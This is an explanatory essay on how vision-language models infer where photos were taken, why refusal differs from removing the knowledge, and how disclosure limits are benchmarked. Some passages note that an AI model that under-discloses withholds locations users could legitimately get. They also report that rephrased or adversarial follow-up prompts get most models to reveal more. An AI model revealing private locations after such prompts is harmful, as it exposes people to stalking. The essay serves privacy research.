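# Declining to state a photo's location versus being unable to infer it

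## Two ways a model can fail to name a place

Photo geolocation means working out where a photo was taken from what it shows, without using GPS coordinates or other metadata in the file. Investigative journalists do it to check footage, and players of the online game GeoGuessr do it with Google Street View images. Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text, can also do it, mostly without training aimed at the task. This is useful in disaster response and navigation, but it also means a stranger can give a chatbot someone's casual snapshot and ask where that person lives.

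A developer who doesn't want a model to reveal where a photo was taken can stop it from stating the location or try to remove whatever lets it infer the location. A user who asks "Where is this?" may get the same unhelpful reply either way. But a model that can still infer the location is more likely than one that can't to reveal it after the user rephrases the question or retrains the model.

Suppose someone posts a photo of the view from a balcony. The end of a shop sign, "elaria", is visible at the left edge. A parked car's number plate has a blue strip down its left side, and a jacaranda stands on the pavement. This photo is the example from here on.

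### From photo to answer

A VLM names a place from this view in roughly three steps. First, the vision encoder, which turns the image into internal features for the language model, extracts the cues, or visible details that carry information about place. Here the cues are the letters, the plate and the tree. Place knowledge then links these cues to places. The letters are the end of the word *pastelaria*, Portuguese for a pastry shop, so Portugal and Brazil are the most likely countries. The plate favours Portugal, because current Brazilian plates have their blue band along the top. Jacarandas grow along many Lisbon streets. Finally, the model states a location at some granularity, or level of precision: "Portugal", "Lisbon", or the building opposite the pastry shop.

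Good human players work similarly. Researchers at Georgia Tech built a benchmark called GeoRC with the GeoGuessr world champion Radu Casapu, who explained how he located one scene. A red hip roof over white walls suggested Spain or Portugal to him, and trees like eucalyptus narrowed that to northern Portugal or Galicia. He chose Galicia because the signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal. The researchers also found that models locate images almost as well as the best players but struggle to explain how, so a model's written reasons are unreliable evidence of the cues it used.

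A model can recognise what a photo shows and still fail to recall facts about it. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, asked 14 VLMs to name the main thing in a photo, discarded the photos that a model misnamed, and then asked a factual question about the rest. Eleven of the 14 answered less accurately than their own language model did when given the name as text. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for instance, scored 19%, while its language model scored 30%. In the paper's example, the VLM recognises the Perito Moreno glacier in a photo but gets the country wrong, while the language model, given the glacier's name, answers Argentina.

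They traced the failure in the weaker models to timing. The language model looks up facts about a named thing in its early layers, but these models finished recognizing the pictured thing only in the middle layers, too late for the lookup. Letting a model reason in writing before it answered helped substantially in some cases (Pixtral-Large rose from 56% to 71%). These were general factual questions, so the percentages do not carry over to geolocation. Still, given these results, naming the wrong country is poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

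The three steps are also a simplification because some of the linking already happens in the vision encoder. In *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small models that each estimate one property from another model's internal features, to predict latitude and longitude. They tested general-purpose models and encoders that had not been explicitly trained in geolocation. The probes reached an R² of up to 0.8 on landmarks and street scenes for those trained on text and images together, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always giving the average location. Encoders trained on images alone mostly averaged below 0.3. Even a small version of CLIP, a widely used encoder trained to match images to captions, scored higher than a much larger image-only encoder.

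The model's answer can depend directly on this internal signal. When Locatelli and colleagues took a photo of the Step Pyramid in Egypt and replaced the more geographic half of one layer's features with those from a photo of the Trevi Fountain, the model placed the pyramid in Rome. Longer outputs became unstable, so this is more a demonstration than a tool. The prompt also affects the location signal. Without a text prompt, it faded in the Gemma model's later layers until the probe could no longer read it. When the prompt asked for coordinates, much more of the signal survived, and in the Qwen model it grew stronger, reaching an R² of 0.88 on landmarks.

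How much place information can be read from an encoder's features depends on the geographic scale. In *Can Vision-Language Models be a Good Guesser?* (2023), a simple probe on the features of the largest CLIP version named the right region for 93% of images, and a visualisation showed CLIP picking out the Chinese characters on a sign. *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested a smaller scale, distinguishing between eight districts and cities within Greater Los Angeles. Simple readouts of CLIP's unaltered features got about 40% right, and retraining the encoder raised that to between 76% and 82%. Some of the gain may come from memorising particular street corners, since four in five test images lay within 50 metres of a training location. Lee, Park and colleagues do not conclude from the low starting figure that the information was missing,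 because a stronger probe might have found it.

Lee and colleagues also erased cues one type at a time. In one retrained model, erasing vegetation changed 7.9% of predictions and erasing sky changed 5.7%, while erasing text or vehicles changed just under 2% each. Vegetation and sky may fill more of the frame, so these figures don't reliably rank the cues by importance. But they are a reason not to assume that the shop sign is the only thing in the balcony photo that reveals the location.

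A model with a search tool and a good description of the balcony view could look up what it had never learned about the place. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* describes chatbots that listed the elements they had detected in a news photo, turned them into search queries, and refined the search until they reached an answer.

### Where each restriction acts

An output-level restriction stops a model from stating a photo's location but leaves its ability to infer the location intact. Developers can train the model to refuse, or add a separate classifier that blocks certain requests or replies. The encoder still picks up the letters, the plate and the jacaranda, and the model can still link them to Lisbon.

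Knowledge-level removal changes a model's weights or training data with the aim of making it unable to infer the location. It acts at an earlier stage, on the cues or on the place knowledge. Examples are unlearning, which is further training meant to erase chosen knowledge, and leaving certain material out of the training data. After a successful removal, the model might still read "elaria" and recognise a jacaranda, but it could not infer Lisbon from them. The entanglement argument concerns whether this can be done without wider damage. It is the claim that geolocation uses the same features and knowledge as general scene understanding.

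The words "meant to" matter in that definition. Refusal training also changes weights, so changing weights is not enough to make a measure a removal. The model must also lose the ability to infer the location. If a developer tries to erase place knowledge but the model only stops mentioning it, the developer has in effect built an output-level restriction and should expect it to fail in the ways such restrictions fail.

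A third approach alters the photo before it is posted, leaving the model's rules for answering and its knowledge unchanged. *GeoShield* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) does this with changes too faint to notice. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that with its version, the share of photos that commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 located to within 1 km fell to below 5%.

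### Four replies to the same question

When someone uploads the balcony photo and asks where it was taken, any of four cases may apply. Here, "know" means being able to infer the location from the photo.

- The model knows and says: "This is Lisbon."
- The model knows and declines: "I can't help with locating private photos."
- The model does not know and says so: "There isn't enough here to tell."
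- The model does not know and guesses: "This looks like Porto."

Restricting what a model outputs is supposed to turn the first case into the second. Removing the underlying knowledge is supposed to produce the third, but it may well produce the fourth.

Someone judging a restriction from outside can't reliably tell from the wording of a reply whether a model declined to name a place or could not infer one. In *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) tested a range of models on 52 photos for the investigative outlet Bellingcat. The commercial service GeoSeer rejected four of them as "not suitable for geolocation", and a Mistral model rejected one for "insufficient information". Both replies give the photo as the reason, but either could come from a model that could not infer the location or from one whose developer chose a tactful way to refuse.

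Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, tested 25 models that newer ones have since overtaken. OpenAI's o4-mini failed to give a usable answer 61.4% of the time, largely because it refused, yet its average accuracy at naming the country was 72%. If most of the failures were outright refusals, the 72% presumably covers only the photos it did answer. The model could therefore probably have placed many of the others, although the refused photos may have been harder. IDEFICS, an open-source model, gave no coordinates in 75.5% of cases but had a country accuracy of 70.1%. Its failure was mainly one of detail, since it still named countries but withheld coordinates or could not produce them.

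A claim that a model "knows" where a photo was taken always needs a level of precision, such as country, city or street. Popular Science's *What to remove from photos before posting online* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all identified a view of the Strand in London, but named only the country for a nearly empty road in Russia. A model may know that a photographed balcony is in Portugal, be guessing when it says Lisbon, and have no information about the street.

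Guesses can also be right by luck. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) includes a test in which models had to find people's homes from the text of their tweets. At least one model reliably placed 135 users within 1 km, but the company attributed 23 of those results mostly to luck, because the model had identified the metropolitan area and named the middle of the city, and the user happened to live nearby. A single correct answer or refusal about the balcony is therefore weak evidence of whether a model knows the location.

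### How well current models do

The same report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, contains the largest recent measurement for photos. Its researchers took 6,000 geotagged pictures from Flickr, balanced them by continent, and dropped those that nobody could locate, such as extreme close-ups. The models had to give a location without metadata or tools such as reverse image search. Four of the models below are Claude models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is open-weight, which means anyone can download its parameters and retrain it.

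| Model | Median error | Photos placed within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

The median error, which half of the photos fall below, is a poor measure of how often a model is very precise, and those precise guesses carry most of the privacy risk. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 have nearly the same median, but Kimi K3 locates 1.7 times as many photos to within a kilometre as Sonnet 5 does, which brings it close to Opus 5 on that measure.

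Anthropic explains the jump from Opus 5 to the Mythos models by better vision and better knowledge of the world. In its example, Mythos 5 correctly placed a pub called the Stags Head in Cape Town, while Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 were misled by a better-known pub of that name in New Zealand and answered Melbourne and Wellington. All three models had the pub's name, but the weaker two couldn't link it and the rest of the scene to the right city, and they guessed.

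The company describes its best models as approaching superhuman ability on outdoor photos. No humans attempted these 6,000 pictures, so the claim relies on a comparison with 458 GeoGuessr duels that Haas and colleagues analysed in 2024. The median error in those duels was 151 km for the top division, 174 km for the next one and 1,714 km for the Gold division, which ranks well below them. Those players could pan and move around in Street View scenes, which gave them more information than a still photo. But the Flickr pictures are not tied to roads and vary much more. Whether the models are approaching superhuman ability depends on which set is easier, and that is hard to say.

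The models may also have memorised some of the photos, since the Flickr collection has been public for years. Locatelli and colleagues, who used the same collection, say memorisation may partly explain differences between models. Anthropic also tested images from after the models' training data ended and reports a similar distribution of results, but gives no figures.

Bellingcat's test, published in October 2026, avoids that problem more directly, because none of its 52 photos had ever appeared online. Postma and Ramalho also deliberately made the set harder than those in their earlier rounds. Several models placed at least 10 of the 52 photos within 1 km, and the best placed more than half within 25 km. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. None came close to reliably finding the exact spot, which is what both investigators and stalkers need. Fifty-two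 photos is a small sample, but 10 out of 52 is 19%, which is inside the range Anthropic found for its stronger models on very different pictures. If the balcony photo were typical of either set, one of the best models would probably get the right part of the country, and it would come within a kilometre of the balcony about one time in five.

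## What the entanglement argument rules out

A developer may want a VLM that can describe the balcony photo in full but can't work out that it shows Lisbon. According to the entanglement argument, no such model is possible, because a full description already contains enough to find the place. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The answers to useful questions about a scene together determine where the photo was taken.
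2. A model with good general scene understanding has internal features that support all of those answers.
3. Features that support the answers also support anything that follows from the answers.

Conclusion: no edit to the features can erase the location and keep every answer.

### The derivation

Call the location L, and call the correct answers to k useful questions about the photo T1, ..., Tk. One answer might be "the sign is in Portuguese" and another "the tree is a jacaranda". If the answers determine the location, there is a function g such that

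L = g(T1, ..., Tk).

The function g is the place knowledge, and the answers are what the model makes of the cues.

Now let F be the features that the vision encoder produces. F supports an answer Ti if there is some readout ri, a rule for getting the answer from the features, such that ri(F) = Ti. Substituting these readouts into the first equation gives

L = g(r1(F), ..., rk(F)),

which is a readout of the location from F. Suppose a developer edits the encoder so that it produces F′ instead. If F′ still supports every answer, the same substitution gives the location from F′. An edit that truly erases the location must therefore destroy at least one of the answers.

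A similar result holds for partial erasure. Let H(L | F′) be the uncertainty about the location that remains for someone who has the edited features, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Since the answers fix the location, this uncertainty can't be larger than the uncertainty about the answers:

H(L | F′) ≤ H(T1, ..., Tk | F′).

A developer who wants to leave two bits of doubt about the location has to accept at least two bits of doubt about the answers.

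A general form of the argument is older than today's VLMs. In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) asks how anyone could build an AI that predicts everything well except what is in your basement. Most facts are linked to many others, so he expects simple attempts to produce an AI with something that isn't technically a model of the basement but plays the same role. Similarly, a good mathematician who must never learn whether 333 is prime would have to avoid multiplying 3 by 111. But he adds that anyone with a practical reason for such a gap could probably accept a partial one, without requiring zero knowledge of the basement and perfect prediction of everything else.

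Haas, Alberti and Skreta (2023) supply part of the argument for photos in *Learning Generalized Zero-Shot Learners for Open-Domain Image Geolocalization*. They describe geolocation as combining subtle visual clues with a general understanding of the world, including weather patterns, political boundaries and the side of the road people drive on. But they were building a better geolocator and draw no conclusion about removing the ability. Locatelli and colleagues, however, found that a limited part of a model's features holds most of the location signal, and they suggest this could be a way to steer or edit models.

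### Four towns and two cues

Suppose a photo comes from one of four equally likely towns, and the only useful clues are the script on the signs and the side of the road people drive on.

| Town in | Script | Driving side |
|---|---|---|
| Portugal | Latin | Right |
| Malta | Latin | Left |
| Greece | Greek | Right |
| Cyprus | Greek | Left |

If the features keep both cues, they determine the town. For example, Greek letters and cars on the left mean Cyprus. If an edit removes the driving side but keeps the script, Greek letters could mean Greece or Cyprus, so the best guess is right 50% of the time. The same is true if the edit keeps only the driving side. To reduce accuracy to 25%, the rate for guessing without the photo, the edit has to remove both cues. Each cue provides one bit of information, and identifying the town takes two, so fully erasing the town removes everything the model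 could tell a user about these scenes.

Losing both cues is necessary but not quite sufficient. An edit could hide each cue and still leave a feature that depends on their combination, such as one that is active only for Latin script with driving on the right or Greek script with driving on the left. This feature gives no information about either cue alone, but it narrows the town's location to Portugal or Cyprus when active and to Malta or Greece when inactive. A developer who tested the two cues separately would find the model's accuracy at chance on both, even though it could still guess the town half the time. The developer therefore has to test for the location itself.

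Real photos have many more cues, and these overlap. The Georgia Tech lecture *Geolocation* includes Radu Casapu's explanation of a scene in Malaysia. A black number plate with white text suggested Malaysia, Indonesia or Singapore. Black chevrons on a yellow road sign fitted Malaysia and Indonesia. Round concrete electricity poles and a sign in English and Arabic favoured Malaysia, and coconut palms suggested the coast. According to the lecture, experts' final answers tend to lie where the plausible regions overlap, and the steps can come in any order, unlike those of a mathematical proof. This closely matches L = g(T1, ..., Tk), where g takes the overlap.

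The lecture also notes that experts don't list every cue. Casapu left out the quality of the road in one scene because the other details were enough. Spare cues make erasure harder because an edit has to break every sufficient combination. If each of the four towns also had a different taxi colour, the towns could still be told apart after an edit destroyed both the script and the driving side.

*AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) tested seven VLMs on 120 photos of commercial and recreational areas, before and after hiding the key text in them. All seven became less accurate without the text, particularly at placing photos within 100 metres or 1 km. Text was therefore important for precision, but hiding it was far from enough to stop the models inferring a location.

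### What the argument constrains

The argument applies most directly to edits that try to erase location from the features. Suppose a developer finds the part of the encoder's output that corresponds to Lisbon and deletes it. If the model can still use the features to read "elaria" and identify the plate's format and the tree's species, they still contain enough evidence to infer Lisbon. Yudkowsky's point about the basement applies here too, since further training may lead the model to rebuild the deleted part from that evidence.

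A model can infer a photo's location and still decline to state it. For example, it can read the Greek letters, see the cars driving on the left, infer Cyprus and reply that it doesn't locate photos. None of the entanglement argument's premises is about what the model outputs, so the argument gives no reason to expect a refusal to damage scene understanding. Refusal training can have side effects, such as refusing harmless requests, but they are unrelated to the link between cues and places.

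The argument also doesn't rule out deleting the place knowledge while keeping the cues, because its three premises require only the cues. The derivation shows that some readout of the location exists, but the model need not contain it. In the four-town case, a model could report "Greek letters, cars on the left" without having learned that people in Cyprus drive on the left. Someone who knew that could still work out the town from the model's features, but the model could only guess between Greece and Cyprus.

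The argument extends to place knowledge only if g consists of generally useful knowledge about the world. This is plausible for some of g. A model that doesn't connect Greek with Greece, or know which side people drive on in Cyprus, would be a poor assistant for a traveller. People also ask about weather patterns and political boundaries, which are Haas and colleagues' examples, for reasons unrelated to photos.

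Other parts of g are much narrower. Casapu placed one scene in a US territory such as the Virgin Islands partly because the bed of a truck was visible, and Google had used a truck to photograph several of those territories. Hardly anyone except a GeoGuessr player would need this fact. Knowledge of bollards, utility poles and road-sign backs by country is probably closer in breadth to the fact about the truck than to knowledge of Greek. A developer could try to delete the narrow facts first, but general facts about language and climate would often still narrow the location. Measuring how much damage such deletions cause in practice would require experiments on unlearning.

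Some useful answers may also depend on knowing where a photo was taken. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Geo-localization*, gave a species classifier both image features and features computed from the photo's coordinates. It got 65.9% of species right with their location features and 62.0% with those from an earlier geolocator. Better location information probably helps because similar-looking species often live in different regions. This is only indirect evidence about VLMs, since the classifier didn't have to infer the coordinates, but it suggests that a model unable to infer a photo's location could become somewhat worse at naming the plants in it.

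Deleting g from a model also leaves it available elsewhere. *G^3* (2022) describes a geolocator that uses guidebook text, so part of its knowledge of places is stored outside the image model. GeoGuessr players publish similar guides for free. Someone with a good description of the cues and one of these guides can supply g themselves.

For the same reason, the argument does constrain one kind of output-level restriction, a requirement that nobody can deduce the place from the answers the model is allowed to give. The derivation then applies with the permitted answers in place of the features. If the model may report both script and driving side, a user with an atlas can work out the town. If the developer forbids one of these answers, the user can still guess correctly 50% of the time, and if the developer forbids both, 25%. The model's weights are irrelevant because the user now applies g.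 A developer can therefore forbid the model to say "Lisbon" without making the model much less useful, but keeping Lisbon secret from a determined user requires restricting descriptions as well. The argument does not establish how much users recover this way in practice.

### Whether everyday answers fix a location

Of the argument's premises, the claim that useful answers determine the location depends most on granularity. In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested models on 1,602 Street View images from 88 countries. The best model, OpenAI's o1, named the right country for 84.5% of the images and had a median error of 183 km. Newer models have since done better. The researchers also used another model to sort the cues mentioned in the models' explanations into 12 categories. GPT-4o most often cited roads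 and infrastructure, urban layout, architecture and vegetation, which are ordinary features that any good description of a street would include. Recognisable landmarks were among its least-cited categories. Jay and colleagues warn that the explanations may not reflect how the models reached their guesses.

Jia and colleagues built this structure into a geolocator. They compiled a bank of geographic concepts, such as "tropical climate", "mountain" and "cathedral", and trained the system to match photos to coordinates through these concepts. With 5% of the usual training photos, it placed 13.2% of a standard test set within 1 km and 68.2% within 750 km, while the earlier geolocator scored 10.8% and 67.6% in the same comparison. Matching through concepts therefore didn't reduce accuracy. But the training could also change what each concept meant to the system, so "cathedral" may have come to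 partly mean "somewhere in Spain". The result is consistent with the premise but doesn't show that the concepts are enough with their original meanings.

A small control in Lee and colleagues' study of Los Angeles is closer to a direct test. CLIP normally chose between the eight districts by comparing a photo with captions that named them, and got 39.0% right. When the researchers replaced the names with descriptions of each district's architecture, vegetation and streetscape, CLIP did nearly as well, at 36.2%. When they assigned the descriptions to the wrong districts, accuracy fell to 11.2%. Lee and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove CLIP matched each described detail to something in the photo.

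People and machines can also locate photos without answering separate questions first. The Georgia Tech lecture describes expert recognition as often too fast to be detective work, and suggests that experts may construct their explanations afterwards. It also covers IM2GPS, a 2008 system that compared a photo's colours, textures and layout with those of 6 million geotagged Flickr photos and used the locations of the closest matches, without identifying a script or a tree. This doesn't weaken the argument, which depends only on the answers being enough to find the place. But location can be inferred from features that aren't the subject of any useful question, and a developer could in principle erase those features without losing any answers.

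That possibility matters most at fine granularity. A model can often infer the country from things people want it to notice, such as language and traffic. Identifying the exact balcony may depend on the pattern of tiles on the building opposite, which few users will ask about. The strongest models in Anthropic's test placed fewer than a quarter of photos within 1 km, so there is no good evidence that everyday answers generally identify an address. The argument is therefore strong against erasing the ability to infer the country and much weaker against erasing the ability to infer the exact site. Legible signs are the main exception, because reading text is among the most useful things a VLM does and a shop's full name can identify a single street.

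### Whether general-purpose encoders carry location

Even if the answers determine the location in principle, a real encoder might support them poorly or keep them in a form from which location is hard to extract. Locatelli and colleagues trained probes to measure how easily location can be extracted. Each probe was a ridge regression, a linear formula with a penalty on large weights. They fitted the probes separately to 41 groups of about 5,000 photos each, including streets, food, people and landmarks.

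Averaged over the groups, the R² was 0.51 for the VLM LLaVA-1.5 and 0.48 for a large version of CLIP. Among encoders trained only on images, it was 0.33 for the 7-billion-parameter Web-SSL DINO, 0.26 for DINOv2-giant and at most 0.05 for ViT-MAE, which learned by filling in hidden patches of images. The type of photo made a large difference, with Web-SSL DINO reaching 0.69 on streets but only 0.06 on objects. More flexible, non-linear probes did not do significantly better.

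Captions probably teach encoders some geography, since people who post a photo of a tram often write "Lisbon" underneath. Image-only encoders are therefore the cleaner test of whether ordinary visual training captures location, and Web-SSL DINO's score on streets suggests that it can. To isolate the effect of text, Locatelli and colleagues compared encoders trained on the same web images with and without the captions.

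| Encoder | Parameters | Training | R² on landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP-huge | 600 million | Images and captions | 0.73 |
| MetaCLIP-base | 87 million | Images and captions | 0.53 |
| Web-SSL DINO | 7 billion | Images only | 0.56 |
| Web-SSL DINO | 300 million | Images only | 0.26 |
| Web-SSL MAE | 1 billion | Images only, filling in hidden patches | 0.14 |

The smallest encoder trained with captions nearly matches an image-only encoder about 80 times its size. The models trained with captions also trained for more steps, so captions may not explain the whole gap.

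A probe can have a high R² and still locate places imprecisely. For five of the best models, the probes' median error on landmarks was between about 960 and 1,170 km. It was 750 to 960 km in Europe and more than 5,000 km in Oceania. A linear readout of the features can identify the right part of the world, but it can't get much closer than that.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, reports that the model could recognise many places and presents a test called Country211 to measure this ability. It also describes locating photos by finding the most similar image, according to CLIP's features, among 1 million photos with known coordinates. This method did about as well as several systems built for geolocation, though not as well as the best. It needed a reference collection but no geographic training. In the terms of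 the derivation, CLIP supplied the features and the collection supplied g.

Later geolocators added geographic training to CLIP. *GeoCLIP* (2023) matched CLIP's image features to GPS coordinates and placed 69.7% of the images in one standard test set within 750 km of their true location, and 45.7% in a harder set. Haas and colleagues trained CLIP further on 1.1 million Street View images with captions naming the town, region and country. Their model beat systems trained on more than 4 million images, without training on the test's own categories. These results show that CLIP's features are a very good starting point for geolocation, but they are weaker evidence that the features already contained the location, since the extra training could have added some of that information.

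The premise has less support at the scale of a city. The version of CLIP that Lee and colleagues used recognised the main object in 89.7% of images from a general test, yet simple readouts of its features did poorly on the Los Angeles districts. A model can therefore be good at general recognition even if its features hold little easily readable information about districts.

### What the Mythos models add

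Anthropic attributes the Mythos models' lead over Opus 5 on photos to better vision and world knowledge. This could be read as evidence for entanglement. If better general abilities also improve geolocation, a developer might be unable to have one without the other.

The evidence is only suggestive. Anthropic illustrates its explanation with one example, the pub in Cape Town, and reports no experiment that changed vision or knowledge while holding everything else constant. The Mythos models might also have been trained on more photos with place names, which would help geolocation without helping much else. Even if general improvements did cause the jump in geolocation, that wouldn't show what else models would lose if a developer removed the ability.

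In the same report's tweet test, where models also had a search tool, the median errors were 20.1 km for Mythos Preview, 20.9 km for Mythos 5 and 21.7 km for Opus 5. On photos, Opus 5's median error was almost five times Mythos Preview's. The tweet test requires no vision, and the search tool can supply some of the knowledge a model lacks. The similar tweet results therefore fit Anthropic's explanation, but they don't show how much of the photo gap comes from vision and how much from knowledge.

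Opus 5 is a counterexample to the strongest version of the entanglement argument, in which geolocation is a by-product of general capability and the most capable model must therefore also be the best geolocator. Anthropic also had the models write flight-control software for simulated drones, using footage from an onboard camera. In the main guidance task, Opus 5 succeeded on 20% of launches, Mythos Preview on 13% and Mythos 5 on 10%. Opus 5 therefore led on a hard technical task even though it was clearly behind at locating photos.

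The test by Jay and colleagues contains a similar mismatch among older models. Qwen2-VL, with 7 billion parameters, named the right country for 72.5% of images, while Llama 3.2, with 90 billion, did so for 36.8%. Qwen2-VL also had a lower median error, at 475 km against 712 km. Size is only a rough guide to general ability, but these results make it hard to believe that a single general factor determines how well a model geolocates.

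Neither comparison refutes the more careful argument. Writing drone software is mostly programming, and a model can be good at it without being able to recognize a jacaranda in a photo. Opus 5 is also a strong geolocator by any ordinary standard, roughly level with players in GeoGuessr's second-highest division. A counterexample would be a model that answers detailed questions about scenes as well as the best models do but can't tell photos of Portugal from photos of Brazil.

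### Shared today and inseparable in principle

Measurements so far show that current models use the same features for geolocation and scene understanding, but not that every possible model must. Locatelli and colleagues found that a probe did nearly as well with about 40% of the dimensions in a model's features (the individual numbers that make them up) as with all of them. In the Qwen models, the top 10% gave 90% of the best score. In LLaVA and CLIP, similar dimensions were important for very different kinds of photo. This looks encouraging for someone editing a model, who would have a fairly small set of dimensions to target.

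But even when a set of dimensions is sufficient for reading the location, the remaining 60% may hold a second copy. An editor needs to measure separately how well a probe does without the top dimensions.

The compact target also holds other information. Locatelli and colleagues could rarely repeat the success of the swap that changed the Step Pyramid's stated location to Rome. Using a small Qwen model and 208 pairs of photos of famous places, they tried to change the stated location while keeping the landmark's name. The best setting, which replaced 60% of the dimensions, achieved both in 11% of cases. It changed the location in 78% but preserved the name in only 12%. Replacing the same number of random dimensions achieved both in 6%.

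This is evidence of entanglement in one model under a crude edit. The scoring required exact matches, so it counted a misspelled name as a failure. Landmarks are also an especially hard case, because "Eiffel Tower" practically implies Paris. An edit that couldn't separate a landmark's name from its city might still separate a street scene's location from the number of cars in it.

The comparison of training methods shows that the training images alone don't determine how much location information can be read from a model. With the same web images, one method produced an R² of 0.14 on landmarks and another 0.73. This doesn't establish that a developer can remove location information by choosing the first method. Locatelli and colleagues didn't test whether those encoders could still support other answers, such as the script on a sign or the species of a tree, and an encoder that captures less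 visual information overall will also reveal less about location.

Only the derivation establishes inseparability in principle, and only for a particular list of answers at a particular granularity. If the list includes script and driving side, no future training method can keep both and erase the difference between Greece and Cyprus. If the developer shortens the list, the argument no longer shows that the model must keep whatever the removed answers supported. For the balcony photo, a developer might give up the ability to recognize plate formats and tree species without many users noticing. Giving up the ability to read text would ruin the model for most purposes, but keeping it leaves "elaria" as a strong clue.

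## Restricting what the model says

A developer who leaves a model's ability to infer locations intact has to decide how precisely the model may state a location, and then enforce that limit. *Granular Privacy Control for Geolocation with Vision Language Models* (Mendes, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to do this with a configurable limit. An administrator sets the most precise location users may get, such as a city, and a moderating model checks each conversation for answers that exceed it. With the limit at "city", a chatbot could place the balcony photo in Lisbon but not name the street.

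GPTGeoChat, a dataset built to test possible moderators, contains 1,000 conversations in which annotators questioned GPT-4v, an OpenAI model, about where photos were taken. Labels on each turn record how precise a location GPT-4v had revealed.

A fixed limit on how precisely a model may state a location applies equally to every photo. In *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026) argue that this suits an organisation with clear rules but not a public chatbot where people upload photos from social media. A "city" limit would stop the model from naming a landmark that the photographer wanted everyone to recognise, but would still let it reveal which city a protester was in.

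### Deciding what a photo warrants

Yang and colleagues base their 1,200-photo benchmark, VLM-GeoPrivacy, on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is appropriate when it follows the norms of its social context. They gathered more than 100,000 photos from public datasets, used a small VLM to pick out those with people, private spaces or other sensitive content, and then selected by hand, favouring hard cases such as a photo with a small street sign in the background.

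Annotators answered seven questions about each photo. Six concern its context, including whether the photographer meant to show the location, whether a face is visible, and whether the photographer probably overlooked a clue. The last asks how precise an answer a model should give:

- **A:** no location, or nothing more precise than a region larger than a country
- **B:** a country or city
- **C:** an exact location, such as a named site, a street or coordinates

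The guidelines default to A for politically sensitive events, unlawful behaviour and children. Two annotators labelled the same 200 photos, and their agreement on this question was 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

A model over-discloses when its answer is more precise than the label and under-discloses when it is less precise. The comparison ignores whether the answer is correct, so "Porto" for the Lisbon balcony still counts as level B. A model that cannot infer a location can therefore appear to be withholding it. GPT-4.1-mini over-disclosed on 29.5% of photos and the larger GPT-4.1 on 44.0%. Yang and colleagues suspect that smaller models abstain more because they are less confident about the location.

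The study tested 14 models, all from 2025 or earlier. In the direct test, the prompt asked where the photo was taken and told the model to choose the most appropriate level of detail.

| Model | Matched the label | Over-disclosed | Under-disclosed | Within 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.7% | 38.9% | 11.4% | 37.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.3% | 11.5% | 39.2% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.5% | 29.5% | 22.0% | 24.2% |
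| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 47.6% | 7.1% | 43.2% |

OpenAI's o3 had the best match rate of the 14 models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had similar match rates but behaved very differently on photos that annotators thought should get no location. GPT-5 gave at least a country for 83.5% of these photos, and Claude did so for 20.4%. Withholding locations also made Claude much less useful, since it placed only 12.9% of photos within 25 km, counting refusals as misses.

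About 40% of the photos have the label A, so a model that refused every question would match the annotators about 40% of the time. The best model did only nine or ten percentage points better.

Some models were better at judging a photo than at acting on that judgement. GPT-5 was right 64.7% of the time when it chose among the three levels in a multiple-choice question that included a summary of the annotators' guidelines, compared with 45.3% when it answered freely. But several open-weight models did worse on the multiple-choice version.

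These were also polite, single questions, and follow-up questions or adversarial prompts made most of the models disclose more.

*Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model from 2026, on 243 of the photos. The model matched the label for 47.3%, over-disclosed on 43.6% and under-disclosed on 9.1%, which is close to GPT-5's pattern. One small model can't represent the current frontier, but its results give no sign that the problem has disappeared by itself in newer models.

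### An instruction in the system prompt

The simplest restriction is a sentence or two in the system prompt, the text that a chatbot receives before the user's message. Chen and colleagues tested a short privacy policy of this kind that told the model to withhold the location if the photo showed a private setting, a child, personal information or clues that someone had probably shared by accident. The policy let the model name a country or city for moderately sensitive photos, and give an exact location only when a public place was clearly the subject.

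The policy barely reduced over-disclosure on Qwen3.5-4B, from 43.6% to 41.7%. On Llama-3.2-11B it reduced over-disclosure from 40.7% to 23.9%, but under-disclosure rose from 20.6% to 40.7% and the match rate fell slightly. Llama disclosed less but did not get better at telling sensitive photos from harmless ones. This may be partly due to the policy's wording, which requires the model to withhold the location whenever a photo contains accidental clues, while Yang and colleagues' annotators allowed a country or city for at least one such photo.

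Examples seem to work better than rules. Yang and colleagues showed models up to three labelled photos that resembled the one in question, and with three examples GPT-5's over-disclosure rate fell by 24.9%. To copy this, a developer needs labelled photos and a reliable way to find similar ones for each upload.

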